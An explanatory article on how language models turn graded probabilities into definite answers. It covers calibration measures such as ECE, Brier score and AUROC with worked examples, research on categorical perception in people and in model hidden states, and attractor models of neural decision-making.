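# Do language models settle on answers discretely, and what does that mean for their confidence?

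## Definite answers and calibrated confidence: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. For each piece, it computes how probable every candidate is and picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model will usually name a single city. The sentence looks the same whether the model gave that city a much higher probability than the alternatives or only a slightly higher one, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that two models which are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them attaches low confidence to its errors. They reviewed the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability scores but no measurement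 of whether confidence matched accuracy.

When a language model gives a definite answer, we can ask how it settled on that answer and whether its confidence matches how often such answers turn out to be right. The model might settle by degrees, or in an all-or-none way, with a graded preference tipping at some point into a fixed choice. Its confidence can be accurate or far too high in either case. The two questions are easy to confuse because a model that settles abruptly sounds like one that must be overconfident, or at least crude about its doubts.

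### From a question to a word

Models work on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*. Each token of the question starts out as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (12 in small models, more than 100 in large ones). Every layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each position's vector on its own. Neither step overwrites the vector; both add to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

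$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$: the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one position in the text. If the model has any internal trace of how well the evidence supports an answer, the hidden states are the place to look for it.

After the last layer the model rescales the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix that has one set of weights per token in the vocabulary. The result is one number for each token, its logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

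$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The user or developer chooses the temperature $\tau$. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. With the same logits, lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.62 and 0.38.

A decoding method then chooses one token based on the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer each time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the weaker candidate would appear in about 27 out of 100 runs. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

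Greedy decoding throws a lot away. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same word as probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

### Where an answer can be discrete

Each word a language model writes is discrete by construction, because decoding picks one item from a finite vocabulary. Even if the model's internal preferences vary smoothly, it writes "Canberra" or "Sydney" and nothing in between. The same is true of numbers, including those a model writes to report its own confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same thing when Qwen3-32B judged whether short texts were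 positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. When they replaced each emitted digit with an average of the possible digits, weighted by the probabilities the model had assigned to them, the number of different values rose to 630, which shows that the coarse output came from a finer-grained distribution.

The architecture does not determine in advance how the hidden state before the word changes as the evidence for Canberra over Sydney grows. It might shift in small steps, or it might jump between a few configurations, as it would if the network had attractors (states towards which a system moves from many starting points). Only measurements inside the model can distinguish these two cases. An intermediate possibility, important for confidence, is that the model fixes its choice but still represents the strength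 of the evidence for it. Decision-making researchers call an internal quantity a decision variable if its sign gives the choice and its size gives the strength of the evidence. The difference between two logits behaves this way in the two-token case. Its sign determines the word under greedy decoding, and its size sets that word's probability.

Abstention means withholding an answer, for example by writing "I don't know", and a rule for when to abstain can set an exact cutoff. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instructs the model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a stated threshold, and otherwise to return exactly "IDK". With the threshold at 0.70, a model that followed the rule perfectly would answer at 0.71 and abstain at 0.69, even though its internal state would be almost the same in both cases.

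Models also seem to apply thresholds that nobody has spelled out. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without a way to abstain and then with one. They fitted the choice to abstain with a logistic curve,

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \cdot \text{confidence} + \beta_D \cdot \text{difficulty}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

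where confidence comes from the first round and difficulty is a control for how hard the question is. The point at which the curve crosses one half is the implicit threshold. The size of $\beta_C$ gives its sharpness: a large value makes a cliff, a small one a gentle slope. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the alternative explanations they tested, such as the topic and wording of the question. So when a model flatly answers some questions and declines others, one cannot conclude that it has two kinds of internal state. A soft cut through a continuous quantity would look much the same from outside.

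### Three readings of confidence

The answer probability is the probability of an answer under the model's output distribution. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to estimate a quantity, such as the chance that the answer is right, from the model's hidden states. Stated confidence is the certainty expressed in the model's output, as a number, a label or hedged wording.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. But different strings can express the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore add up the probabilities of all the strings that express the same answer. They estimate this sum by sampling many responses and counting how many express each answer.

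Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities can be accurate while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so anyone who calls a model "well calibrated" has to say which measure of confidence they mean.

### Calibration and discrimination

Every measure in common use needs two things for each answer $i$: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$ that equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with frequency:

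$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that occurs}$$

When a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration describes a collection of answers, so it does not guarantee that 70% is the best available estimate for any one of them. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns that a calibrated score is an average over all the answers that receive it, and some of those answers may be much more likely to be right than others.

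Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of answers departs from the ideal. One sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, but the value depends on how one draws the bins, and a model can easily reach zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this "bucket collapse" and notes that the resulting confidence is of little use.

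The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

To see what it rewards, take a group of answers that all carry confidence $p$ and of which a fraction $q$ are right. Their average score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term vanishes when $p = q$, so honest reporting always gives the lowest score. The second term depends only on how mixed the group is. Summing over groups, with $w_k$ for the share of answers in group $k$ and $\bar{y}$ for the overall accuracy, gives a decomposition that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in full:

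$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is an error term. It equals $\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, which is ECE with the gaps squared instead of taken as absolute values. Resolution is $\sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2$, and it grows as the groups' accuracies move away from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. It depends only on the fraction of answers that are right, so changing the reported confidences doesn't affect it.

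Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half:

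$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave AUROC unchanged.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always gives the same answer to each, and gets 80 right. Measuring its confidence by how often its repeated answers agree would give 1.0 on every question and an ECE of 0.2. But agreement is a bad measure of confidence here, and the model's consistency doesn't require using it. If the model instead assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated. The 80 right answers each contribute $(0.2)^2$ and the 20 wrong ones $(0.8)^2$, so the Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. AUROC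 is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one.

Now suppose the model has exactly two internal levels. It is "sure" of 60 answers, of which 54 (90%) are right, and "unsure" of 40, of which 26 (65%) are right, so the total is still 80. Reporting 0.9 for the sure answers and 0.65 for the unsure ones is also perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score falls to $0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.2275 = 0.145$. The improvement of 0.015 is the resolution term, $0.6 \times (0.1)^2 + 0.4 \times (0.15)^2$. AUROC rises to about 0.69.

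The model can also assign badly chosen numbers to the same two confidence levels. If it reports 0.99 when sure and 0.90 when unsure, the ranking does not change, so AUROC stays at 0.69, but the Brier score is worse than that of the model that reported 0.8 throughout.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 if sure, 0.65 if unsure | 0 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
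| 0.99 if sure, 0.90 if unsure | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.69 |

Discrete confidence can therefore still be calibrated, even with only one or two levels, but a small number of levels limits how finely confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose half of the 60 sure answers had a 98% chance of being right and the other half 82%. Reporting 0.9 for all of them is still calibrated, but it hides the difference between the two halves. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that no later adjustment of the reported numbers can recover such a difference. An adjustment can change 0.99 to 0.9, but it cannot assign different numbers to answers that were reported at the same level.

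A real case comes close to these figures. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a small model with 2 billion parameters, mostly on questions about a given passage. It got 81% of 10,705 answers right, and a constant forecast at that accuracy had a Brier score of 0.16. When the model rated its own answers, it used eight distinct values. Those ratings had a low ECE of 0.07 and a Brier score of 0.15, but their AUROC was close to chance. They also trained a probe on the last hidden state, which takes a weighted sum of its 2,304 numbers and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The probe had a much worse ECE of 0.22, and its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than the constant forecast's. But its AUROC was 0.88, and its resolution was 0.064, against 0.012 for the self-ratings. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked the self-ratings,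 which were a poor guide to which answers to check by hand. The probe's calibration error can be repaired, and removing it would lower the Brier score to about 0.09. However, this is one small model, and the probe had the advantage of training on the same sort of questions. It carried over only modestly to other question sets.

The number of levels can also mislead, because it only limits how informative a confidence signal can be. How close the signal comes to that limit depends on whether the levels follow the evidence. The self-ratings had eight values but a resolution of 0.012, while the imaginary model gets 0.015 from two. When Merdjanovska and colleagues turned a handful of stated values into hundreds or thousands by reading the digit probabilities, average AUROC across their four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

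A model could fall short of that ceiling in two ways. It might lose the strength of the evidence when it settles on an answer, and neither a probe nor better training of its reports could then recover it from the settled state. Or it might keep the strength in its hidden states but not fully reflect it in the confidence it reports. Kumaran and colleagues found signs of the second. Both answer probability and stated confidence carried only part of the confidence information that they could decode from the hidden state just before the answer. Whether models generally keep graded information about the evidence after settling on an answer, and whether that information reaches the confidence they report, are empirical questions.

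## Categorical perception in people and in language models

In 1957 the psychologist Alvin Liberman and colleagues played American listeners a series of synthesised syllables that ran in even steps from "ba" to "da". The listeners told a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they told apart two equally spaced syllables within either category, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal recount in *Categorical Perception* (2020). Researchers have since found this effect, called categorical perception, in other languages, each with its own category boundaries, and for musical intervals, colours and faces morphed from one person into another. Some animals show it too.

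If a language model treated evidence the way these listeners seemed to treat sound, its hidden states would fall into separate groups before it chose a word, and might no longer reflect how strong the evidence was. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists three signs of categorical perception. When people label the items in a series, their answers switch abruptly at the category boundary, which gives a sharp identification curve. When they compare neighbouring items, their accuracy peaks at the boundary. The internal representation also stretches there, so two items on either side of the boundary lie further apart than two equally spaced items within a category. Researchers can measure this stretching in a neural network, but in people they usually infer it from the labelling and comparison results.

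### Whether listeners lose the detail

On the strongest reading of the 1957 result, listeners hear only the category. That makes a quantitative prediction. In a common comparison test, a listener hears sound A, then sound B, then a repeat of one of them, and says which one it was. Suppose the listener keeps nothing but a label for each sound and guesses whenever A and B got the same label. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of labelling A and B as "ba", the chance of a right answer is

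$$P(\text{correct}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_A - p_B)^2$$

If listeners call two sounds "ba" 95% and 90% of the time, their predicted accuracy at telling the sounds apart is 0.501, barely above chance. For a pair at 90% and 10%, it is 0.82. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, the classic criterion for categorical perception is that labelling predicts discrimination in this way. Consonants fit the criterion better than vowels, but experiments show that listeners can also detect differences within a category.

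The formula predicts a peak at the boundary even for a listener with perfectly gradual hearing who answers by recalling labels, so the peak alone doesn't show that what people hear is stretched there. McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, reviews 50 years of experiments and calls the effect an "artifact of task demands". McMurray argues that the encoding of sound is largely continuous, and that listeners keep fine detail because it helps them interpret speech flexibly. A steep labelling curve doesn't show that perception is discrete either, because someone with only two buttons to press has to divide the series somewhere, just as a model's abstentions can come from a threshold on continuous confidence.

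Measures that don't depend on the final choice mostly support McMurray's view. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment with words that ranged from "beach" to "peach" in voice-onset time, the delay between releasing the consonant and starting to voice the vowel. Listeners clicked on a picture of the word they heard while a camera tracked their eyes. They looked at the peach more often when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was zero, even on trials where they clicked on the beach. In *Continuous Perception and Graded Categorization*, brain responses varied with voice-onset time, independently of category, until about 100 milliseconds after the sound. *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* reports that children's speech categories also become more gradient as they grow up, which would be surprising if the aim of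 development were to discard detail.

Zyryanov (2025) found a similar pattern in how people interpret ambiguous words such as "fly". Their explicit judgments fell into categories, while their neural processing followed the likelihood of each meaning continuously. An all-or-none choice can therefore have a graded state underlying it, so the sharpness of the choice is poor evidence about the state.

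### Why learning categories stretches a representation

McMurray's objection concerns what people's behaviour can show about their hearing. Artificial networks do stretch their representations, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why they should. Let $x$ be an input's position along a series between two categories, and $P(x)$ the probability that it belongs to one of them. Deep inside a category, a small step in $x$ hardly changes that probability. Near the boundary the same step can change it a lot. Fisher information measures this kind of sensitivity. For two categories it is

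$$F_{\text{cat}}(x) = \frac{P'(x)^2}{P(x)\,(1-P(x))}$$

where $P'(x)$ is the slope of $P$. A second quantity, $F_{\text{code}}(x)$, measures how much the network's internal activity changes, relative to its noise, for the same small step. Where $F_{\text{code}}$ is large, the network can distinguish close neighbours. In a layer with many neurons, imprecise coding loses information about the category, and the loss is

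$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F_{\text{cat}} / F_{\text{code}}\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all inputs, with common inputs counting for more. Imprecision is expensive where $F_{\text{cat}}$ is large and cheap where it is small, so a network with limited sensitivity to go round should concentrate it near the boundary. Under one natural constraint the best solution is $F_{\text{code}} = F_{\text{cat}}$.

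Suppose the log-odds of the category rise along the series at a steady rate $k$. Then $F_{\text{cat}} = k^2 P(1-P)$, which is $0.25k^2$ at the boundary and $0.0099k^2$ where $P$ is 0.99, a ratio of about 25. Discriminability, the standard measure of how well an observer can tell two neighbours apart, is proportional to the square root of Fisher information, so under the ideal solution it is about five times higher at the boundary than where $P$ is 0.99.

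This argument doesn't require the network to make a hard decision. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that under cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the best possible output is the probability of each category given the network's activity. A network that followed the theory perfectly would stretch its representation near the boundary and still output 0.55 for an input that was 55% likely to belong to the category. The stretching helps it get these probabilities right where they change fastest. The paper also corrects a detail of the earlier account by showing that sensitivity can peak slightly off the boundary, towards the category whose members vary more. The derivation assumes wide layers, little noise and an underlying space of few dimensions, so it is only a guide to what to expect from a language model.

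In earlier experiments, they built smooth series of images between two handwritten digits and measured the distance between neighbouring images in each layer. Before training, these distances were roughly equal along the series from a 4 to a 9. After training, the distances peaked at the boundary between the two digits. In a similar network, the peak, averaged over many series, was larger in deeper layers. *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning* (2023) computed the Fisher information itself for a 4-to-9 series, averaged over ten networks, and found the same peak.

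A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs gave a more extreme result. Its early layers responded most to a tongue sticking out of a mouth. Its last hidden layer distinguished two neighbouring images only if they were on opposite sides of the boundary between cat and dog. So a network trained only to classify can lose nearly all the detail within a category just before its output. But a language model has to predict whatever comes next, and the detail may matter for that.

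Outside image classification, the effect varies with the model. *Sylber* (2024) interpolated between pairs of rhyming words and fed the results to speech models trained without labels. The Sylber model, which represents speech syllable by syllable, showed a clear boundary between the two words, while the older HuBERT showed a less prominent one. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) tests another such model, Wav2Vec2.0, on the ambiguous speech sounds used by psychologists, to see whether it uses knowledge of a language's sound patterns when it encodes them. Colours from different categories are often far apart physically as well, so *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) removes physical distance statistically before comparing vision models with human colour categories. Its categories overlap, so a shade can be partly blue and partly green.

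### Numbers around 10 and 100

Cacioli tested language models with numbers, which vary continuously in size but have a sharp boundary where the number of digits changes. The six models had 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Five were tuned to follow instructions, and the sixth was the untuned base version of one of them, Llama-3-8B. Each number from 4 to 20 appeared in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli recorded the hidden states at every layer, averaged them over four sentences, and measured the distance between every pair of numbers. Cacioli also used a second set of 13 numbers from 70 to 130.

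The paper compared how well five formulas predict these distances. Here $B_{ij}$ is 1 if the numbers $x_i$ and $x_j$ lie on different sides of the boundary and 0 otherwise.

| Distance model | Predicted distance |
|---|---|
| Continuous | $\lvert\log x_i - \log x_j\rvert$ |
| Additive | $\lvert\log x_i - \log x_j\rvert + \lambda B_{ij}$ |
| Multiplicative | $\lvert\log x_i - \log x_j\rvert\,(1 + \gamma B_{ij})$ |
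| Purely categorical | $B_{ij}$ |
| Linear | $\lvert x_i - x_j\rvert$ |

The main comparison was between the continuous and the additive model. Cacioli fixed $\lambda$ at 1 in advance, so the additive model could not gain an advantage by fitting an extra parameter. Each model was scored by Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the predicted and measured distances. With natural logarithms, a boost of 1 is large because 4 and 9 are only 0.81 apart, so the additive model ranks every pair that crosses 10 above every pair that doesn't. It would score higher than the continuous model if its ranking was closer to the measured one than the logarithm's alone, even if the measured distances didn't follow that strict order.

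The additive model fit best at both boundaries in every layer that Cacioli had designated as primary (15 to 23 per language model). Its advantage disappeared in the earliest and latest layers. Each number in the table is the additive model's correlation minus the continuous model's, averaged over the primary layers.

| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Control at 150 | Hot/cold | Invented words in order |
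|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +0.023 | +0.319 | +0.017 | −0.062 | +0.012 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | +0.032 | +0.305 | +0.016 | −0.069 | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.060 | +0.268 | +0.042 | −0.038 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | +0.063 | +0.279 | +0.016 | −0.027 | +0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.035 | +0.162 | +0.012 | −0.009 | +0.017 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.087 | +0.476 | +0.012 | −0.039 | +0.007 |

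The effect at 100 is large and hard to attribute to something else, but the effect at 10 is small. To test whether an arbitrary boundary would do as well, Cacioli repeated the analysis with boundaries at 15 and 150. At 15, the continuous model did better in all six language models, but at 150 the additive model did slightly better. Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may affect the numbers around 150. However, the control values at 150 overlap with the effects at 10. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the value is 0.017 at 150 and 0.023 at 10. The case for a real effect at 10 rests mainly on the control at 15 and on a separate regression, in which crossing the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variation in distance, depending on the language model, after accounting for logarithmic distance.

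The additive model also fit better than the multiplicative one at most primary layers in five of the six language models, while the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were split. Crossing the boundary seems to add a roughly constant offset and leave the underlying scale of magnitudes unchanged.

### Format or meaning

Temperatures from −20 to 100°C help test whether the boundary lies in the written form of the numbers or in their meaning. Their meaning changes from cold to hot at about 22°C, but "21" and "23" look alike in writing. The continuous model fit the temperature data best in all six language models. Cacioli concludes that a discontinuity in format is enough to warp the geometry, but that knowing a category is not enough in this setting.

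The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. "Hot" and "cold" are vague, as Cacioli acknowledges. The temperature range also crosses zero and 10, where the way numbers are written changes within the cold category, which could hide a weaker effect at 22°C. In four of the six models, the additive formula did less badly at the hot/cold boundary than at a meaningless one at 43°C, so meaning may still have some influence.

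To test for the effect without any number format, Cacioli assigned 17 invented words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", to positions in a sequence. There was no consistent effect when the prompt did not mention the order, but when the prompt spelled it out, adding a boundary at the position corresponding to 10 gave a small advantage. In Phi, the hidden states then followed the order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, but the advantage of adding a boundary was only 0.007. So a model can learn an ordered scale in context without breaking it into groups. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen, however, the effect was about half the size of the effect for real numbers at 10.

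The term "format" also needs care, because the models tokenize numbers differently. Four of the instruction-tuned models encode "9" and "10" with different numbers of tokens. Llama encodes each as a single token, so the network receives no direct signal that "10" has more characters. Its warping must come from what it learned in training about how people use those tokens. The base version of Llama also showed the effect, so instruction tuning did not create it.

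### Warped distances and actual choices

When Cacioli asked the instruction-tuned models to classify each number as having one digit or two, only Gemma switched its answer exactly at 10. Qwen switched at 11 or 12, Llama's preference changed gradually but never crossed one half, and Mistral and Phi stayed near one half. The representations of all five models stretched at 10, and the sharpness of a model's labelling did not predict the amount of stretching. Mistral mostly picked an option by its position in the list, which suggests trouble with the test format. Llama and Mistral also chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, so they handle these numbers well on another task. Cacioli's interpretation of the results as categorical geometry without explicit knowledge of the category may therefore go too far.

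That near-perfect accuracy left no room for a discrimination peak, so the study could not test the second mark. Cacioli used the gap between the two options' logits in place of accuracy. The gap was already large for pairs on the same side of the boundary and somewhat larger for pairs that crossed it (7.77 against 8.39 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example). The difference was statistically significant in every model but Phi.

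To test whether the warping drives the comparison, Cacioli trained a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to separate numbers below 10 from the rest, then pushed the hidden states along the direction the probe found. The strongest push changed the logit gap by 0.621 at layer 5, by 0.242 in the opposite direction at layer 8, and by only 0.018 at layer 16, which is in the middle of the range where the warping is clear. Between layers 5 and 16, the effect of pushing along this direction fell by a factor of 34, while the effect of random pushes of the same size fell only about fourfold. So in this one model, changing the warping made little difference to the choice where the warping was easiest to see.

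The number representations also keep detail within categories. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the average step between other neighbours, so numbers such as 7 and 8 or 12 and 13 are still well separated. Around 10, the continuous formula alone reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.93 at its best layer. A probe could still read both a number's size and its side of the boundary from such a state. The number representations lose far less detail than the last hidden layer of the cat-and-dog network.

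Reading a number is also different from settling on an answer. Cacioli took the hidden states from sentences that mention a number but ask no question, so the distances between them show how far apart two inputs land. Showing that a model settles discretely would require following its hidden state on an ambiguous question to see whether it moves to one of a few end states and returns there after a small push, as it would if those end states were attractors.

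## How attractor networks turn graded evidence into one choice

An attractor draws a system in from many starting points, which together make up its basin. *Models of attractor dynamics in the brain* (Fakhoury, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from monkeys that appear to show neural activity moving towards attractors. The monkeys saw blends of two familiar photographs and matched each blend to one of the originals, while electrodes recorded neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. Between 100 and 200 milliseconds after a blend appeared, the neurons' firing depended on how much of their preferred photograph it contained. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, blends that were mostly the preferred photograph produced nearly the same response as the photograph itself. Blends that were mostly the other photograph still produced graded responses,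 so the convergence was only partial.

A system can therefore hold graded evidence and lose much of it a fraction of a second later. Models of decision-making explain how a network could do this, and what information it might have left for reporting its confidence.

### Two populations that compete

The standard circuit comes from *Probabilistic Decision Making by Slow Reverberation in Cortical Circuits* (Wang, 2002). The circuit simulates a task in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right, the rest move at random, and the monkey reports the shared direction by moving its eyes. The percentage of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the strength of the evidence.

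The circuit has two groups of excitatory neurons, one for each direction. Each group receives a noisy input, which is slightly stronger if the dots favour its direction. Neurons within a group excite one another, so a small rise in the group's activity leads to a further rise. Both groups also excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, which suppresses them both, so a rise in one group's activity reduces the other's.

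When the dots appear, the two firing rates stay close together for several hundred milliseconds. Then one group pulls ahead and ends up at about 20 spikes per second, while the other ends up at about 3. This happens even at zero coherence, where the network chose each side on about half of 1,000 simulated trials. Most of the randomness comes from background activity in the brain, which is much stronger than the signal from the dots. When Wang removed all random variation from the dots' signal, accuracy hardly changed.

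The competition has to be slow, because a network that picks a winner at once cannot use evidence that arrives later. Individual neurons and synapses forget within milliseconds. Wang's circuit relies on NMDA receptors, whose current takes about 100 milliseconds to fade, and on feedback, which stretches that time further. If each bit of activity regenerates a fraction $w$ of itself, the effective memory is

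$$\tau_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\tau_{\text{synapse}}}{1-w}$$

With $\tau_{\text{synapse}}$ at 100 milliseconds and $w$ at 0.95, the memory lasts 2 seconds. The network's decisions are sensitive to connection strength. When Wang made the connections within each group slightly stronger, the network decided in half the time, and its accuracy at 6.4% coherence fell from 72% to 60%. When the connections were too weak, the activity of the two groups never diverged at low coherence.

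After the dots disappear, the winning group keeps firing, which lets the network hold its choice until the response. The level of this activity doesn't depend on the dots' coherence, so it preserves which side won but not how strong the evidence was.

Wang also reversed the direction of the dots partway through a trial. With weak evidence in both directions, an early reversal changed many choices, and the effect shrank steadily as the reversal came later. A reversal after about 700 milliseconds had no effect. But a much stronger reversal could still overturn the choice after a second, and at a coherence above 70–80% it always did.

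### How this differs from adding up evidence

Psychologists often use a simpler account, the drift-diffusion model. It keeps one running total $X$ of the evidence for option A minus the evidence for option B:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = (s_A - s_B) + \text{noise}$$

The total $X$ drifts towards the better-supported option, but noise makes it wander. When it reaches a fixed threshold on either side, the model chooses the option on that side. Until then, $X$ is a decision variable whose sign shows which option is ahead and whose size shows by how much.

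In the drift-diffusion model, evidence counts equally whenever it arrives before the total reaches the threshold. In Wang's circuit, an early lead reinforces itself, so early evidence can count for more. Nothing in the drift-diffusion equation stops the total at the threshold or keeps it there, so the model needs a separate rule to end the decision and a separate memory to hold it, while an attractor both ends the decision and holds it.

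Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes attractor models from drift-diffusion models. Bitzer, Bruineberg and Kiebel (2015), in *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making*, note that the two make mostly the same predictions, with subtle differences that tend to favour attractors. For example, according to *Neural circuit dynamics underlying accumulation*, brief pulses of extra motion affect neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex less when the pulses come late, as an attractor network predicts. This is some evidence for attractors, but not decisive, because a pulse also has no effect if it arrives after a drift-diffusion model has reached its threshold.

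### The boundary between two basins

Wong and Wang (2006), in *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions*, reduced the circuit's 2,000 neurons to two variables. $S_1$ and $S_2$ describe how far each group's slow synapses are open, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = -\frac{S_i}{\tau} + (1-S_i)\,\gamma\, r_i$$

The first term closes the synapses, with $\tau$ equal to 100 milliseconds. The second opens them in proportion to the group's firing rate $r_i$, scaled by a constant $\gamma$, and has less effect as $S_i$ approaches 1. The groups compete through their firing rates. Each group's rate rises with its own $S$ and with the evidence for its side, and falls as the other group's $S$ grows.

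With only two variables, every state of the network is a point on a plane. Before the dots appear, the network has three attractors. Both groups are quiet in one, and a different group fires strongly in each of the other two. An evenly balanced stimulus removes the quiet state and creates a saddle point between the other two. A saddle point attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. The line of states that lead exactly to the saddle is the boundary between the two basins.

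Evidence shifts this boundary. At 6.4% coherence, the quiet state where the decision starts already lies inside the basin of the right answer, and the network makes an error only if noise carries it across the boundary. On the way it tends to pass near the saddle, where it moves slowly. Wong and Wang use this to explain why the monkeys took longer over errors than correct choices. Above about 70% coherence, the wrong attractor meets the saddle and both disappear, so the network makes the right choice however much noise there is.

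### A worked example

Roxin and Ledberg (2008), in *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, show that a wide range of such circuits can be reduced further, to a single equation, near the point where the two winning states first appear:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \eta + \mu X + \gamma X^3 + \sigma\,\xi(t)$$

$X$ is the lead of one population over the other. The constant $\eta$ is proportional to the difference between their inputs, $\mu$ depends on the input they share, and the last term is noise. Setting $\mu$ and $\gamma$ to zero gives the drift-diffusion model. For a simple attractor model, set $\mu$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to −1, leave out the noise, and write $I$ for the evidence:

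$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + I$$

The term $x$ makes a lead grow, and $-x^3$ stops the growth once the lead is large. Without evidence, the system can rest at 1, at −1 or at 0, but the slightest push away from 0 sends it to 1 or −1.

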